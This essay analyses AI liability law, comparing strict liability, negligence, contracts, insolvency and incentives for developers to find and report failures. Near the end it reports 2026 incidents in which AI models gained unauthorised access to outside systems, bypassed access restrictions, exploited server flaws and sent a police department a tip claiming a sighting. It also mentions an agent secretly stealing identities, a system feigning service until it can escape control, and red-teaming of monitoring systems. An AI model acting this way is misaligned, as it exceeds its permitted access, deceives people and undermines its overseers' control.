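But developers also make many smaller choices about what a model will do. Ramakrishnan's example is how readily it answers questions about safe and unsafe doses of a common medicine. Suppose that answering brings in $200,000 of revenue and gives users $3 million of benefits they don't pay for, but causes $1 million of expected harm because some people use the information to hurt themselves. A strictly liable developer loses $800,000 by letting the model answer. A general subsidy makes no difference, since the developer receives it either way. Only a subsidy for this feature would help, and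 a legislature could hardly write one for every kind of question. Under negligence, a court can find that answering was reasonable. Ramakrishnan admits that court errors and legal costs would still make developers too cautious, and he suggests judges should perhaps dismiss many such claims early.

The disagreement is about how developers would respond to the threat of paying damages. Weil expects that they can often make models much safer without making them much less useful, as when the developer in the table moves from standard to high care. In that case, strict liability mostly improves safety. In the medicine example, it mostly makes the model less useful, because the cheapest way to avoid paying damages is to refuse to answer. Both situations will arise, often in the same model, so the argument about external benefits is a stronger case for treating some kinds of harm differently than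 for applying negligence to all of them.

Misuse is the clearest candidate for different treatment. Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a novice learns enough to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the developer would owe the victim the stolen money. More testing would hardly help, because honest students need the same skills. The developer could reduce its expected payment only by making the model teach less well. A developer could also have to pay if a university carelessly adapted the developer's model for diagnosing rare diseases. General-purpose models have so many possible uses that such losses are hard to foresee or insure.

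Supporters of strict liability have proposed narrower versions. In *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It*, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. One version would cover only abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Ramakrishnan doubts that courts could decide which capabilities qualify. A model that can attack critical infrastructure on its own is dangerous, but it is unclear whether a model that finds flaws in sophisticated code is too, since defenders also need that ability. To decide, a court would have to weigh risks against benefits, as it already does in negligence cases.

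A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design, SB 358, uses a different test. A developer would be liable if its system did something that would be a tort if a human had done it, and neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended this or could reasonably have foreseen it. Weil's example is a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business, after which the agent secretly steals people's identities. The bill would not make a developer pay for the theft from the wallet, because the thief intended it. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions. He and Weil are therefore closer on agents that commit crimes on their own than their general positions suggest.

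### Contracts and industry standards

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, fears that tort liability could end the software industry's dynamism. In *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)*, he notes that contracts once assigned most liability, and in *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, he suggests bringing them back. AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent. A developer might agree to cover large losses for a florist but much smaller ones for a hospital, where the risks are greater. In return for taking part, the developer would be protected from tort claims.

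Contracts can reward care well when the customer is the potential victim. A customer that would suffer the $100 million accident, and could see how much care the developer had taken, would pay up to $9 million more for a model made with high care than for one made with none, which is well above the $5 million cost of that care. If the customer could not see the difference, it would not pay extra, and the developer would have no reason to take care. Ball therefore wants developers to publish basic information about training, reliability and security, ideally alongside a large industry of independent evaluators.

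Contracts work much less well for bystanders. If a stranger suffers the accident, neither the developer nor its customer has a financial reason to count the loss. The developer's totals are then zero, $2 million and $5 million, so it takes no care. Weil makes the same point about markets in general, since strangers can't put pressure on a company by going to a competitor, as dissatisfied customers can. Ball says the contracts could provide compensation for third parties and lawmakers could set minimum terms. That could work, but the incentive would then come from lawmakers' terms rather than from the bargain. Ball also says his system probably would not cover catastrophic risks on its own.

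He also offers a more conventional compromise. Companies or a standards body would write down the industry's best practices, and a developer that followed them would not be liable. In the table, this corresponds to a negligence rule under which the industry chooses the required care. An industry that pays for care but not for harm has a reason to choose the $2 million version.

Ball's compromise does have one advantage over mandatory rules, since a developer could depart from the official practices and accept the liability. Suppose a startup finds a way to reach a 1% risk for only $500,000. Including expected damages, it would pay $1.5 million outside the safe harbour and at least $2 million inside it. It would choose the cheaper method, and the public would be safer too.

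### How lower profits can reduce safety spending

In the three-level example, the developer always makes the same number of sales. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, drops that assumption and finds that liability can either raise or lower safety spending. In Tsoy's model, one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it for customer service. The provider decides how much to invest in safety and negotiates access fees with each business. The businesses can add their own safety training before they compete for customers.

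In the main version of the model, only the businesses pay when something goes wrong, for example when a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking. The provider still benefits from safety, because a safer model commands higher fees, but it may invest too little since it does not receive the full value of the improvement. An extension makes the provider liable too. For each unit that a business sells, the provider then expects to pay

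*a<sub>p</sub> + b<sub>p</sub> / N<sup>β</sup>*

where *N* is the combined safety investment of the provider and that business, and *β* measures how quickly investment reduces accidents. The first term is a cost that no amount of investment can remove. The second shrinks as *N* grows. This is a form of strict liability, since the provider pays for accidents however much it has invested.

The incentive to invest in safety depends on a product of two factors:

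*(1 − a − a<sub>p</sub> − w) × (b + b<sub>p</sub>)*

The first factor is the highest price any customer would pay, set at 1, minus the unit costs that safety investment cannot reduce. These costs are the businesses' own costs (*a*), the provider's unavoidable liability (*a<sub>p</sub>*) and the cost of running the model (*w*). The second factor is the accident cost that investment can reduce, for the businesses (*b*) and the provider (*b<sub>p</sub>*). Liability raises the second factor but lowers the first.

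Suppose the highest price is $1, the margin is 60 cents and the reducible accident cost is 1 cent. The margin times the reducible cost is then 60. New liability adds half a cent of reducible cost. If it also adds 2 cents of unavoidable cost, the product rises to 58 × 1.5 = 87, and safety investment goes up. If it instead adds 30 cents of unavoidable cost, the product falls to 30 × 1.5 = 45, and investment goes down. Liability therefore raises safety spending when investment can prevent most of the accidents the provider would pay for, and may lower it when most are unavoidable.

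Tsoy attributes the fall to lower profits, which limit what companies can invest. In the equations, higher costs reduce sales, so each safety improvement prevents fewer accidents and is worth less to the companies. Lower safety spending does not necessarily mean more total harm, because fewer sales also mean fewer occasions for accidents. A smaller safety budget therefore does not by itself show that liability has failed.

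A law's effect also depends on whether it creates new liability or only moves it. If a regulator shifts part of the businesses' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and neither safety investment nor anyone's profits change. This result depends on both sides bargaining over fees and safety together, which a small business buying access on standard terms usually cannot do.

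Tsoy's model is theoretical, and it covers everyday errors that become rarer with more safety training, not catastrophes. For such errors, it gives a reason to be wary of damages that a developer cannot reduce by taking care. In the three-level example, the $8 million charge made care pointless only because it replaced liability for accidents. In Tsoy's model, an unavoidable cost can reduce care even when it is added to that liability.

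## How insolvency and shared liability weaken the reward for care

The three-level example assumed that the developer could pay for a $100 million accident. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) analyzed what changes when the injurer cannot pay in full. Someone with $30,000 who causes $100,000 of harm loses $30,000, the same as if the accident had done only $30,000 of harm. The victim bears the other $70,000, so it gives the injurer no reason to be careful. Shavell called anyone in this position judgment-proof, even if they could pay part of the damages.

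### When the developer cannot pay

Suppose the developer has only $70 million or $30 million left for damages after paying for its safety work. The table shows its expected total cost, including the cost of care.

| Rule and money available ($ million) | No care | Standard care | High care | Developer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, 70 available | 7 | 5.5 | 5.7 | Standard care |
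| Negligence requiring high care, 70 available | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | High care |
| Strict liability, 30 available | 3 | 3.5 | 5.3 | No care |
| Negligence requiring high care, 30 available | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | No care |

High care costs $3 million more than standard care. For a strictly liable developer with $70 million, it reduces expected damages by only $2.8 million, so the extra care isn't worth the cost. Under negligence, high care frees the same developer from liability and saves it $3.5 million, so it takes high care. A developer with $30 million has so little to lose that no level of care is worth its cost under either rule.

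Negligence does better than strict liability only in a middle range of wealth. In this example, the developer takes high care under negligence if it has more than $60 million, but under strict liability only if it has more than $75 million. Below $60 million, it takes the same inadequate care under both rules. Shavell proved a general version of this result. Care under strict liability rises gradually with the injurer's assets, but under negligence it jumps to the right level at some point before those assets cover the whole loss.

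Ramakrishnan uses this result to argue against strict liability for mass harm. He imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion in assets choosing between two ways to release a model, one with a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in damage and the other with a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so it would choose the more profitable release. This is the flat penalty from the discussion of marginal deterrence. Under negligence, choosing the safer release might save the company by persuading a jury that it had acted reasonably. Ramakrishnan adds that a company's general counsel could use this prospect to argue for better testing and safeguards, but would have no such argument under strict liability.

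In his second example, a developer worth $5 billion has a model with a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. It can choose a programme that cuts the risk to 1% for $10 million, to 0.5% for $50 million or to 0.1% for $200 million. The $200 million programme is best for society, because it costs $150 million more than the $50 million one but prevents a further $800 million of expected harm. Under strict liability, the developer's expected total costs for the three programmes are $60 million, $75 million and $205 million, so it chooses the cheapest.

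Ramakrishnan thinks negligence would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger programmes. On his own figures, it could do so only for the $50 million programme, which costs less than the $60 million the developer would otherwise expect to lose. Even with no precautions, the developer's expected loss is only 2% of $5 billion, or $100 million, so no rule that threatens only the company's assets would lead it to spend $200 million on the other programme.

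Shavell therefore looked at remedies outside ordinary damages. A regulator can require precautions whatever a company is worth, provided it knows which ones to require. A legislature could bar companies with too few assets, but that would exclude some careful ones. Shavell's example is a chemical plant that could cause millions of dollars of harm but whose expected harm is about $100,000. A small company might cover that expected cost and run the plant reasonably safely, yet fail a $2 million asset test. He also considered compulsory insurance and criminal penalties, since a manager can go to prison even if the company has no money.

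### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil accepts that a court cannot collect damages for a true catastrophe. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes punitive damages that would make developers pay for part of this risk in advance. Courts would award them after a near miss, in which a model does harm that its developer can pay for but that reveals a risk of something much worse. *Your AI Breaks It? You Buy It* gives the example of a system that reveals its misalignment early enough for its developer to reprogram it or shut it down. A system more aware of its situation might have pretended to serve its users until it had a chance to escape human control.

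Suppose a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, so the expected harm is $1 billion. If it also has a 10% chance of producing a near miss, punitive damages of $10 billion per near miss would bring the developer's expected payment to $1 billion. A very large company could afford this. But if the chance of a near miss were only 0.5%, the award would have to be $200 billion, and if there were no near misses, the developer would pay nothing. Weil (2024), in *The limits of liability*, acknowledges that his proposal fails for risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

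A developer might also find it easier to prevent near misses than catastrophes. If a filter cut the chance of a near miss from 10% to 2% but left the chance of a catastrophe unchanged, it would save the developer $800 million in expected punitive damages. Weil concedes this problem in *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, and wants the size of the award to depend heavily on whether preventing that kind of near miss would also reduce the catastrophic risk. That would reward the right precautions, but a court would have to estimate how the risk of a near miss is related to the risk of a catastrophe that has never happened.

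### Paying for a careless partner

When several companies contribute to one injury, one company's lack of money can leave another to pay its share. Under proportionate liability, each company pays only for its own share of the fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the whole award from any of them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a $100,000 loss for which the victim is 1% at fault, a rich defendant 1% and a poorer defendant 98%. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect $99,000 from the rich defendant. A company that has paid more than its share can usually bring a contribution claim against the others to recover the excess.

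A contribution claim helps a developer only to the extent that the other company can pay. Suppose a developer's model and a deployer's carelessness together cause a $100 million accident. A court would assign 10% of the fault to a careful developer or 50% to a careless one, and the rest to the deployer. The table shows what the developer pays in the end.

| Rule and deployer's assets | Careful developer pays ($ million) | Careless developer pays ($ million) |
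|---|---|---|
| Proportionate liability | 10 | 50 |
| Joint and several, deployer has 100 | 10 | 50 |
| Joint and several, deployer has 70 | 30 | 50 |
| Joint and several, deployer has 20 | 80 | 80 |

If the deployer can pay its share, the contribution claim restores the careful developer's whole advantage. If the deployer has only $20 million, the developer can recover no more than that however careful it was, so the advantage disappears.

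Even then, the developer has a reason to prevent accidents. An accident that costs it $80 million is worth more effort to prevent than one that costs it $10 million. It also has a reason to refuse customers that are careless or short of money. But it loses the reward for having a smaller share of the blame after an accident. If liability depends on negligence, a developer with no fault still pays nothing, so the biggest difference in what it pays is between 0% and 1% of the fault.

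Some courts reduce this effect when several solvent defendants remain. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California appeals court divided an insolvent party's 50% share of the fault between two others in proportion to their own fault, so their shares rose from 10% and 40% to 20% and 80%. An equal split would have given them 35% and 65%. For AI, a 2026 Colorado law divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases, while the revised EU directive on defective products provides for joint and several liability.

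### How mock jurors divide the blame

A careful company might fear that jurors will find it slightly at fault just so the victim can collect. In a November 2026 experiment with 199 Americans, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether rules with such thresholds influence verdicts. Each participant judged two of four accidents involving generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam and an agent that deleted business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the system and the system. The researchers then explained that an AI system cannot be legally at fault and asked them to divide fault again. Finally, participants learned the rules on who pays and divided fault a third time, while a calculator showed the financial results.

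The control group learned only proportional rules. Each of the other participants also learned one of four threshold rules. Two of these made the company liable for the whole award, one if the company bore any fault and the other if it bore at least 51%. The other two denied the victim any compensation, one if the victim bore any fault and the other if the victim bore at least 50%.

After participants learned the rules, only 10 of 258 verdicts in the threshold groups crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Together, the four threshold rules raised the share of verdicts on the side that favoured the victim by 3.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6), but none had a statistically significant effect by itself. One participant raised the company's share from 10% to exactly 51%, citing a possible assurance about data safety that the scenario had not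 mentioned.

These results are mildly reassuring for careful companies, but the participants did not hear from lawyers or deliberate with one another, and the researchers did not tell them which party could afford to pay. The estimates for individual rules are also imprecise. For the 51% rule, the data are compatible with anything from a small effect in the company's favour to a 15-point effect against it.

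Ordinary mistakes about fault may be a bigger danger to a careful company than deliberate attempts to help the victim. The researchers wrote two of the scenarios so that the company had not contributed to the harm. Among participants who judged both, 13 of 106 verdicts still put some fault on the company before the participants had heard the rules on payment. A mistaken finding of 5% fault costs the company 5% of the damages under proportionate liability, but it could cost the company the whole award under full joint and several liability.

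Some errors went in the company's favour. In the first round, 36% of participants put some fault on the AI system in at least one scenario. When they had to reassign that fault, they gave part of it to the victim or the user in 73% of those verdicts. In most of these, they roughly scaled up everyone's existing share, and only 27% of verdicts gave the victim or user more than a proportional increase. Nguyen and colleagues want joint and several liability for companies and users that handle generative AI negligently, partly because users often cannot pay the extra share. That would protect victims when fault shifts to the user, but not when it shifts to the victims.

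### Superfund as a test

American law on toxic waste combines strict and shared liability, and the companies liable are often insolvent. Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act (CERCLA), known as Superfund, in 1980, after chemicals seeped out of a landfill at Love Canal in New York State. The law can require owners and operators of a contaminated site to pay for cleaning it up. Liability is generally joint and several, and it is retroactive, so it covers waste that companies buried before the law existed.

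The law could not reward care in disposing of that older waste. A company that had followed the best practice of 1965 could owe as much in 1985 as one that had ignored it, and neither could change what it had done. Careful disposal of new waste does reduce a company's expected bill, because it makes contamination less likely. But a careful company that shares a site with careless ones may have to pay for their waste too. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) reports that cleaning up a site on the national priority list costs $43 million on average, and that the Love Canal cleanup took 21 years and cost $400 million.

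Liability also discouraged people from buying polluted land, since they could become liable for waste already there. In 2002 Congress exempted buyers who investigated the site before the purchase and met certain other conditions. Plausibly Exogenous' *Pollution* (2025) notes that the change made industrial land easier to sell. The exemption rewards buyers for investigating, which they can control, unlike the earlier pollution.

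In a 1987 US General Accounting Office report, insurers and industry representatives disagreed about whether Superfund encouraged care. Insurers objected that strict liability weakened the incentive because a company's potential liability did not depend on its standard of care. Industry representatives said that companies had become more careful.

Alberini and Austin (1999), in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, studied the states' own versions of Superfund, which cover less serious sites. Some of these laws used strict liability and others negligence. The number of states with strict liability rose from 27 in 1987 to 40 in 1995. For each state and year in that period, they counted the people injured in chemical spills at plants.

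States with frequent and serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so comparing states by their actual laws can make the policy look harmful. In that comparison, states with strict liability had more than twice as many injuries as otherwise similar states, and about 40% more after accounting for permanent differences between states. When Alberini and Austin replaced the actual law with their estimate of each state's probability of adopting it, strict liability appeared to cut injuries by about half.

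The reversal is a good reason not to blame strict liability for the higher injury numbers, but the 50% reduction is much less certain. The method requires factors that influence a state's choice of law but don't affect later injuries in any other way. Alberini and Austin relied partly on past spills and injuries, which probably help to predict later injuries regardless of the law. In a separate estimate covering only strict-liability states, the decline was smaller, about 10% over five years.

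### Moving risk into smaller companies

A wealthy company can partly escape liability by giving its most dangerous work to a company with little money. In 1973 Allied Chemical handed production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm run by two of its former employees. Pesticide dust covered the plant's floor, and emissions sometimes stopped traffic nearby. The Environmental Protection Agency fined Life Sciences $3.8 million but never collected the money, because the firm was by then worth $32.

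In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (1990), Ringleb and Wiggins investigated whether this was common. They looked at diseases that appear long after workers are exposed to a hazard, a delay that gives a company plenty of time to move assets out of reach. They used regressions to study how many small firms entered the US economy between 1967 and 1980, when liability for such diseases expanded, and linked the legal change to substantial changes in the entry of small corporations in risky sectors. Alberini and Austin describe the result as many small firms moving into the industries with the highest potential liability. This fits the theory, but counts of new firms cannot show how many of them took over dangerous work from larger ones.

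Alberini and Austin found a similar pattern in their spill data. In states with strict liability, a 1% increase in the number of manufacturing plants with fewer than 20 employees was associated with 1.24% more injuries, while the number of larger plants made no difference. In states with negligence, a 1% increase in the number of larger plants was associated with 1.73% more injuries. They took this as a sign that strict liability had led larger firms to pass dangerous work to smaller ones. The number of employees is only a rough guide to wealth, though, since a small plant may belong to a rich corporation.

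A corporation can also keep the work in a subsidiary, whose debts the parent usually does not have to pay. An AI company could do the same by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets. One of Shavell's remedies is to make the parent liable as well if it can control the subsidiary.

Akey and Appel studied what happened when the Supreme Court limited this remedy. Federal appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company was liable for a subsidiary's Superfund site. In some regions, a parent was liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could control it. Other regions required much more, such as fraud. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court rejected the broader tests. The ruling reduced parents' exposure in the first group of regions but changed little in the second.

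Akey and Appel compared plants in the two groups from 1994 to 2003, using data on 6,953 parent companies. They made these comparisons among plants with the same parent and among plants that used the same chemicals. Over the five years after the ruling, toxic pollution of the ground rose by 5–9% at the affected plants relative to the others. The affected plants also became 15–17% less likely to take steps to reduce pollution, such as modifying equipment. They found no clear change in production or employment, which suggests that the plants polluted more because they took less care, not because they produced more.

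This is stronger evidence than the comparison of state laws, because the change came from a national ruling rather than from states responding to their own spills. The increase in pollution was concentrated among the less solvent subsidiaries, where Shavell's theory predicts the largest effect. The plants reported their own emissions, but the EPA audits suspicious figures and can penalise false ones. The study shows that companies respond to the prospect of paying, and that some take less care when a subsidiary's insolvency would protect the parent. It doesn't show whether strict liability works better than negligence.

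## Why a developer may avoid finding and reporting its own failures

A developer that can afford to pay damages may still be able to lower its expected payment by not finding out what its models have done, rather than by making them safer. Suppose an AI agent has been copying customers' private files for months. If nobody at the developer reads the agent's logs, the victims may never learn where their files went. Reading the logs would let the developer stop the copying, but it would also create evidence for the victims' lawyers.

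### Preventing wrongs and looking for them

The law professor Jennifer Arlen (1994) analysed this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. Arlen and Kraakman (1997) extended the argument in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, which deals with companies that must pay for their employees' wrongs. A company can take preventive measures, such as tighter security at a painkiller warehouse, which make wrongdoing harder or less profitable without changing the odds that the authorities penalise the company. It can also take policing measures, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, which make wrongs more likely to be discovered.

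Strict liability encourages a company to prevent wrongs, because it won't have to pay for the ones it prevents. Policing, however, can increase the company's liability. A securities firm that tapes its brokers' phone calls will deter some fraud, but the tapes are also evidence of any fraud that still happens. Arlen and Kraakman mention the trading firm Princeton Newport, whose own documents and recorded calls the government used as evidence against it.

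In their main example, a company's employees commit five wrongs if it doesn't monitor them, and the government has a one in five chance of detecting each. If the company monitors them, they commit only three, but the chance of detection rises to one in two. The company therefore expects to pay penalties for one wrong without monitoring and for one and a half with it. It saves money by not monitoring, and a higher penalty increases the saving.

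Even when monitoring reduces the company's expected penalties, the reduction can be too small to give it enough reason to monitor. Suppose monitoring cuts the number of wrongs from five to two and raises the chance that each is detected from one in five to one in three. If each wrong does $10 million of harm and carries a $30 million penalty, monitoring prevents $30 million of harm but saves the company only $10 million in expected penalties. A higher penalty would strengthen the incentive to monitor, but it would also lead the company to spend too much on prevention and give up some worthwhile business.

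Arlen and Kraakman wrote about deliberate wrongs but thought the same basic structure suited accidents under strict liability. Monitoring deters a broker who fears prison, but monitoring an AI model helps mainly by letting the developer fix what it finds. So the developer's incentive to look depends on how much future harm a fix would prevent compared with how much past harm the search would expose.

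### A search that does not pay

Suppose a fault in a model has already caused $50 million of harm, and there is a 20% chance that someone will trace it to the developer. A $1 million search would find the fault in time to prevent another $40 million of harm. But the search would raise that chance to 80%, because it would leave records and several employees would know the result.

The search is worthwhile for society. But under strict liability with damages equal to the harm, the developer's expected cost is $41 million if it searches ($1 million plus 80% of $50 million) and $18 million if it doesn't (20% of $90 million), so it doesn't search. Doubling the damages would strengthen the incentive not to search, because the expected costs would rise to $81 million and $36 million.

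Strict liability rewards testing before release, but it treats developers the same whether or not they search for failures afterward. The search cuts the total harm by 44% but makes the developer four times as likely to pay for what remains. It would save the developer money only if it prevented more than $155 million of further harm. A developer that has already retired the model has even less reason to search, because there is no further harm to prevent.

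The result depends heavily on how likely outsiders are to discover the fault on their own. If that chance were above 46%, searching would be cheaper for the developer than not searching. Strict liability may therefore be enough for an obvious failure, such as a hack that the victim notices and can trace. It is more likely to fail for harms that are hard to connect to a model, such as slightly worse medical advice given to thousands of people.

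### Charging less for reported failures

In *Optimal Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994), Shavell and a fellow economist, Louis Kaplow, proposed letting violators who report themselves pay a guaranteed penalty slightly below what they would otherwise expect to pay. Violators then do better by reporting, and the discount is small enough that it hardly weakens deterrence. The state also saves the cost of investigating people who come forward. Arlen and Kraakman note that anyone who dislikes risk finds a guaranteed payment easier to bear than a gamble.

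In the example, any guaranteed penalty below $17 million would lead the developer to search and report. At $16 million, searching and reporting would cost the developer $17 million in total, compared with $18 million for not looking. The discount would prevent $40 million of harm while reducing the developer's cost of having caused the failure by only $1 million.

A discount is easier to arrange for a fine than for compensation. If the developer paid a discounted $16 million in place of damages, victims with $50 million of losses would be $34 million short. A legislature could make up the difference from public funds, or limit the discount to fines and punitive damages. The second option costs victims less but may not change the developer's choice, because the developer would still owe $50 million in compensation, more than the $18 million it expects to pay if it stays ignorant.

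A $16 million penalty also gives the developer too little reason to prevent the failure. An alternative is to charge the full harm to a developer that reports the failure, and the harm divided by the 20% chance of discovery to one that doesn't. Searching and reporting then costs the developer $51 million, while not looking costs it $90 million on average, since it faces a 20% chance of a $450 million penalty. The developer's costs now match society's, so it has the right incentive to prevent failures and to look for them.

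The threat of having to pay $450 million works only if the developer has enough money. If it had only $200 million, its expected cost of not looking would be $40 million, and it would again prefer not to look. In this example, the developer needs more than $255 million for the threat to work.

After searching, the developer must decide whether to report what it found. Under ordinary strict liability, it could fix the fault quietly and face an 80% chance of paying $50 million, or $40 million on average. Reducing the penalty to $45 million for developers that report would therefore not give it a financial reason to do so. The penalty after reporting has to be lower than the expected penalty for concealing a known failure.

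### The composite regime

Arlen and Kraakman propose combining a high default penalty with a lower one for companies that monitor, investigate and report properly. The lower penalty is still substantial, because it equals the harm divided by the probability of detection when the company polices itself well. The table applies this to their example of either five or three wrongs, assuming each wrong does $10 million of harm and monitoring costs $5 million.

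| Penalty for each detected wrong | Company's expected cost without monitoring ($ million) | With monitoring ($ million) | Company's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | 20 | 35 | No monitoring |
| $50 million | 50 | 80 | No monitoring |
| $50 million, or nothing if the company monitors | 50 | 5 | Monitoring |
| $50 million, or $20 million if the company monitors | 50 | 35 | Monitoring |

Under the last rule, the company's costs are the same as society's, $50 million without monitoring and $35 million with it. Removing liability for companies that monitor would also make them monitor, but, like careful firms under negligence, they would then have no financial reason to reduce the $30 million of harm that remains. That is why even a company that does everything right pays $20 million for each detected wrong. The company would also report what it found, because concealing a wrong that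 the government had an 80% chance of discovering would cost $40 million on average.

The higher default penalty also makes a company's promises to monitor more believable. Under strict liability, a company could announce that it will review its brokers' calls, then save money by never listening to the tapes. Brokers can work this out, so the announcement may not deter them. But a company has a good reason to listen if it would otherwise lose a $30 million discount.

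A composite regime is demanding for courts, which must decide whether a company monitored well enough and estimate how likely detection was. Arlen and Kraakman think the first task is manageable because a court can ask whether one more measure would have prevented enough harm to justify its cost, without having to design the ideal programme. Estimating the likelihood of detection is harder, partly because a wrong that has been discovered will seem easy to detect in hindsight.

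An all-or-nothing discount could also discourage monitoring. A company that monitors carefully might stop if it fears losing the whole discount because one employee fails to report a wrong. Arlen and Kraakman therefore suggest partial discounts where courts or employees are likely to make mistakes.

A simpler alternative would bar the authorities from using a company's own findings against it, so that searching for failures would no longer increase its liability. But Arlen and Kraakman doubt that companies would trust prosecutors to ignore the findings and build the same case from outside evidence. If the findings stayed secret from everyone, prosecutors could not use them against guilty employees either.

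### Red-team records, incident reports and investigations

Red-teaming before release, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, is mostly preventive because there is no past harm to expose. The testers' notes become a serious legal risk mainly if they record a danger and the developer releases the model without dealing with it. This risk gives developers a reason to fix the problems they find, but it may also discourage them from testing for problems they don't expect to be able to fix.

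Outside testers make it harder for a developer to control what a search for failures finds. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) describe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* how a member of the evaluation group METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. They want developers to disclose whether they have tested their models' ability to consistently fool the systems that monitor them.

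An incident report can increase a developer's risk of liability, because victims can learn from it who harmed them and how, which may be the proof of causation they lack. An internal investigation creates the same risk and often records more detail, including who knew about the problem and when.

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosing highly autonomous uses of AI inside a company could attract scrutiny, and that regulators might still find the practices concerning if the company published only summaries. They argue that identifying such uses is still in developers' interest because it lets them act before a serious incident. In the example above, the developer benefits only if the search prevents more than $155 million of further harm. The argument is strongest for problems found early, when there is little past harm to expose and much future harm to prevent.

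### What can make ignorance more expensive

A legal duty to report known failures can, by itself, give a developer more reason not to look for them. If the developer had to report whatever its search found, the chance of having to pay would rise from 80% to 100%. Searching would then cost $51 million, while not looking would still cost $18 million. The law would also need to require developers to look, with an expected penalty greater than the $33 million difference if they don't.

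Some current rules do require developers to examine their own models. Charnock and colleagues point out that California's SB 53 requires developers to assess catastrophic risks from their internal use of models and send the state quarterly summaries. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires a description of how a model is used, including in developing other models. But neither specifies what information about internal deployments developers should disclose, so a developer may be able to comply without examining those deployments closely.

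Record-keeping duties work differently because the logs exist whether or not the developer examines them, and victims can ask a court for access. A failure is then more likely to be discovered even if the developer doesn't search for it, which raises the cost of not looking. In the example, if logs raised the chance of such a discovery from 20% to 50%, the cost of not looking would increase to $45 million, and the developer would search.

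A developer might delete its logs or never keep them. Courts can counter this with an adverse inference, an assumption that the missing records would have hurt the party that failed to produce them. In American federal courts, though, this remedy for lost electronic records generally requires that the party had a duty to preserve them and intended to deprive its opponent of them. A developer that never recorded its model's actions may therefore avoid the inference. A statute could close this gap by requiring logs and allowing an adverse inference whenever they are missing.

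Whistleblowers also make secrets harder to keep. Arlen and Kraakman list bounties for people who report certain frauds, and laws that make managers personally liable for failing to report some violations. But employees can report only what someone has noticed, so whistleblowing does more to discourage a developer from hiding known failures than to make it look for unknown ones. It could even discourage searching, if each search leaves more employees with a result they might report.

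Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence gives developers some protection when they fix a problem after an injury. If a developer retrains a model, for example, a plaintiff cannot use the change to prove that the developer was negligent or that the product was defective. The plaintiff may still use it for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible if the developer disputes this.

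The rule protects repairs better than searches. Courts have often let plaintiffs use evidence from the investigation that led to a repair, even where evidence of the repair itself is excluded. The example developer would search only if the protection cut its chance of paying after a search from 80% to below 34%. Excluding only the repair is unlikely to do that.

### Disclosures by AI developers in 2026

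Even without a discount for reporting, some developers have looked for their own failures and published them. On 30 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic announced that its own models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

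Anthropic had found three such incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company noticed in August, while assembling material to share with METR, that this search had missed some transcripts. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which occurred in January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, found no other cases as serious and notified everyone affected.

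In October, Anthropic published a further report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It described less serious behaviour, such as exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and bypassing restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. Some cases involved American government websites. In one, a model sent a police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone who matched a description (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency involved. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

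These searches show that a developer may look for its own failures even when the law gives it little reason to. Reputation, published safety commitments and sincere concern about safety can outweigh the legal risk. But Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact, so disclosing them probably created little liability. The disclosures are therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do after finding $50 million of harm that nobody else knew about.

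A developer gains less by keeping quiet about a failure if it expects outsiders to publish first. Anthropic, for example, did not fully control what became public about Claude Mythos 5, one of its most capable models. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute published its own account of tests in which the model had taken unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) followed in October.

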